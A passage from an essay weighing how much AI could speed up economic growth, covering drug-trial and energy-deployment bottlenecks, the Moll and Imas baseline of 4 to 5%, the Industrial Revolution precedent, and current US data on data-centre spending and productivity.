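None of this mathematics makes aeroplanes cheaper. Engineers simulate airflow without a theorem about the equations, and number theorists had already worked out much of what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true. The effect on living standards depends largely on how many other fields are like mathematics in this respect.

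### Medicine and energy, where tests and construction take time

Economists have begun to estimate how much the gains would differ between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports scenarios in which AI takes over the non-physical part of research, doubling scientific output in some fields and raising it 15-fold in computer science and statistics. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, those figures would mean that non-physical work makes up half of research in the fields where output doubles and about 93% in computer science and statistics.

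Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the number of experiments researchers can run will be the main limit on progress in biomedicine, chip research and robotics.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei is much more optimistic, predicting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. At that pace, a drug that would have taken ten years to develop would have to be ready in one, but a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

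However, long trials can delay a surge in new drugs without shrinking it, because many trials can run at the same time. Suppose AI produces ten times as many promising drugs, hospitals have the patients and money to test them all, and each trial takes five years. The number of drugs completing trials each year would stay the same for the first five years, then rise tenfold.

The supply of patients for drug trials is harder to increase than the supply of AI research labour. Producing ten times as many new medicines would take roughly ten times as many volunteers, unless AI gets better at predicting which drugs will work. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to one in five, the same number of patients would yield twice as many medicines. Even perfect prediction would yield only ten times as many.

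The delay also matters more when researchers need the results of one trial to design the next. If each round takes five years, only three rounds fit into 15 years, however quickly AI analyses the results. This is the same limit as Ord's generation time for AI systems. AI could ease it by finding early signs that reliably predict whether a treatment works, so that doctors needn't wait for the final outcome. Regulators would still have to agree to accept these signs.

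New energy technology often takes longer to deploy than to invent. Suppose AI designs a power plant that halves the cost of electricity, and that power companies replace 4% of their plants each year. After ten years the new design supplies 40% of the electricity, and the average cost has fallen by 20%, or about 2.2% a year. Companies would replace plants faster if the new ones were cheap enough to justify scrapping old ones early. Halving the cost might not be enough, because the old plants are already built and scrapping them saves only their running costs.

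Earlier technologies spread slowly even when plainly useful. Inference Magazine notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power for American machinery until about 1920. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, but companies sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990. AI has spread faster so far, partly because anyone with a phone can use it, but that ease of access doesn't extend to rebuilding a factory around it.

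### Growth of 4 to 5% or more than 10%

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas agree that AI capabilities are exploding but still expect fairly modest economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest 4 to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for rich countries over the next 10 to 15 years, though they call the uncertainty enormous.

They advise people to think about how much richer a country could become before thinking about growth rates. Doubling income in 15 years seems like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. The table extends their calculation to other rates.

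| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

After a slow start, growth must be faster later to reach the same income. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average 6.1% over the next ten for income to double by year 15.

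Moll and Imas readily accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. An ordinary textbook model will produce it once machines can replace workers, because labour then stops being a limit. But they think five conditions must all hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest to make it.
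- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology itself improve explosively.

Weak links affect the second condition. If industries run by AI expand by 30% a year and everything else by 2%, the economy grows by 7.6% when people spend 20% of their money on the AI-run industries, but by only 3.4% when falling prices bring that share down to 5%. For the economy to grow by 10%, the share would have to stay at 29% or more, even as those industries' products became cheaper every year. People may well prefer to spend the savings on a bigger house in a good location, or on a human teacher for their children.

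The third condition gets less attention. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle observes that studies of AI are nearly all about how much it could raise productivity and rarely about what the extra productivity would be for. 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) reports a more optimistic view from Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who described a company model in which, under certain conditions, AI raises American output by nearly 50% by 2030, or roughly 10% a year. But Clark also said growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions to support it.

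The five necessary conditions are probably not independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also be good at automating other work and at finding new things for people to buy. Treating them as independent can make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had a 70% chance of holding, for example, independence would imply only a 17% chance that all five hold.

The best reply from those who expect double-digit growth is that partial automation would be enough if it came quickly. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations with the group's economic model, GATE, in which growth may pass 20% a year once AI does 30% of all economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that automation over less than ten years could bring a short surge of explosive growth even if some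 tasks still need people.

A calculation with the weak-link formula shows why speed matters so much. The table shows the total gain in output from AI that is infinitely productive at a third of the economy's work, spread over different periods.

| Time that automation takes | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.3 | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.5 | Extra growth per year, σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
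| 10 years | 1.8% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 5 years | 3.5% | 8.4% | 28% |

If σ is 0.5 and automation takes 15 years, total growth is a little under 5%, including the usual 2%, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. If the same automation took five years, growth would exceed 10%, then fall back unless AI also took over physical work or made research much faster. The two sides could therefore agree on AI's eventual effect on the economy and still disagree about double-digit growth, only because one expects companies to adopt AI three times as fast. If σ is as low as 0.3, growth stays below 10% even when automation takes five years.

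Inference Magazine takes a position between the two, expecting AI to add 3 to 9 percentage points to yearly growth in the near future, probably towards the lower end because of bottlenecks.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent

People who expect explosive growth often cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. British income per person grew by about 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652. Growth then rose until it settled at about 1.02% by 1850, roughly 15 times the old rate. They argue that since this happened once, growth could rise tenfold again, from 2% to 20%.

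Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, thinks the precedent is misleading. Before the Industrial Revolution, single years with 0.7% growth, ten times the long-run average of 0.07%, were fairly common. Years in which today's economy grows at ten times its long-run average are much rarer. The 15-fold acceleration of the Industrial Revolution turned what had been a good year into a normal one, whereas 20% growth would be unlike anything rich countries at the technological frontier are used to.

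Clancy therefore compares the acceleration with the usual variation in growth from year to year. By that standard, an equally large change would raise growth in today's most advanced economies to about 2.8%. The historical acceleration was also slow, with growth rising by less than one percentage point over about two centuries. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, adds that the whole British economy grew by 2.3% a year in its strongest period, about as fast as the American economy has grown since 2000. His figure is higher than Clancy's partly because the British population was growing.

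Clancy's argument removes one reason to expect a tenfold acceleration but gives no reason to rule one out. The 2.8% is not a ceiling. Bad harvests may have caused the year-to-year swings in medieval incomes, and the size of those swings doesn't determine what a new technology can do.

A better case for the precedent rests on the cause of the acceleration, which *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes to technologies that let people produce more without more land, until then the main limit on output. AI could similarly let output grow without more human labour. How much it could do so depends on human labour's share of the work of making and running AI, including building chips, power stations and data centres. If that share is small, AI labour can multiply without a matching increase in human workers. The post calls this share the most uncertain number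 in its argument and says that no one has studied it seriously.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in poorer countries catching up with richer ones. Their growth shows that a society can build factories, move workers and change its habits at that speed. But these countries were adopting technologies that others had already invented and tested. A country at the frontier would need AI to supply new technologies just as fast.

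### AI's effect on the American economy so far

Building data centres for AI raises GDP during construction, as any building project does. AI can also raise productivity, which lets the same workers and machines produce more. Only this second effect resembles the growth in the models.

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that investment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would be a larger share of the economy than the canal, railway or electrification booms took.

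Yet Furman, a Harvard economist, estimates that the boom had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. Spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and more willing to spend. Together, the extra data centre spending and the rise in share prices raised GDP by about 0.6%. These gains are cumulative since mid-2024, and Furman expects them to reverse if the boom ends and share prices fall.

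His simulation leaves out productivity. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise it slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but that most of the rise began before generative AI came into wide use.

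The figures also depend on the measure of productivity. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder showed growth of only 0.2% over the year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by about 3% a year.

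Limited use explains much of why AI has had little effect on productivity so far. Goldsmith-Pinkham cites surveys in which about 25% of American companies use AI and about 40% of adults use it for work, but only 5% of working hours involve it. If AI made people 20% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

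The current data rule out very little. They show that AI had not transformed the economy by late 2026, which neither side disputes. They would look much the same whether AI's effects were going to stay small or most companies had not yet started using it seriously.

### Observations that would separate the positions

The positions lead to different expectations for the next five to ten years. The first column of predictions in the table describes an acceleration that stays within AI research and similar fields.

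| Measure | Narrow acceleration | Growth of 4 to 5% | Double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity in industries that use AI but don't make it | Close to its past trend | Clearly higher, rising over a decade | Several times the past rate within a few years |
| New medicines that complete trials | Little change | A gradual rise | A severalfold rise after the first delay |
| Share of spending on what AI produces | Small | Falls as prices fall | Stays high despite lower prices |
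| Physical work done by machines | Little change | Grows with investment in robots | Grows nearly as fast as cognitive work |

Productivity outside the technology industry is probably the most useful of these. Total GDP can rise because companies are building data centres, and AI companies' productivity can rise because of narrow capabilities. A sustained increase in productivity in hospitals, construction and transport would be much harder to explain without broad capabilities.

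Automation and growth also need to be compared directly. If AI came to do 30% of all economically useful tasks and growth stayed at 4 or 5%, GATE's prediction of 20% growth would look badly wrong. If growth passed 10% while people still did most of the work, that would undermine much of Moll and Imas's argument about weak links.

In medicine, the number of new drug candidates will rise first, but it will be the weakest evidence of faster progress because it measures the intellectual work that AI has made easier. A higher success rate among drugs that AI helped design would be better evidence, and could appear within a few years as the early trials finish. Researchers could also check whether trials are getting shorter.

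Moll and Imas warn that GDP may not fully capture AI's effect on people's welfare. For example, a cheap pill that replaced years of expensive treatment could lower measured health spending while making patients far better off, so deaths and years of healthy life are worth tracking alongside GDP.

Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will not grow by 15% or more in any year through 2033. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports odds of four to one against such growth, which would be fair to someone who gave it a 20% chance. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. But they would win even if growth reached 12%, which is far above the baseline they defend.
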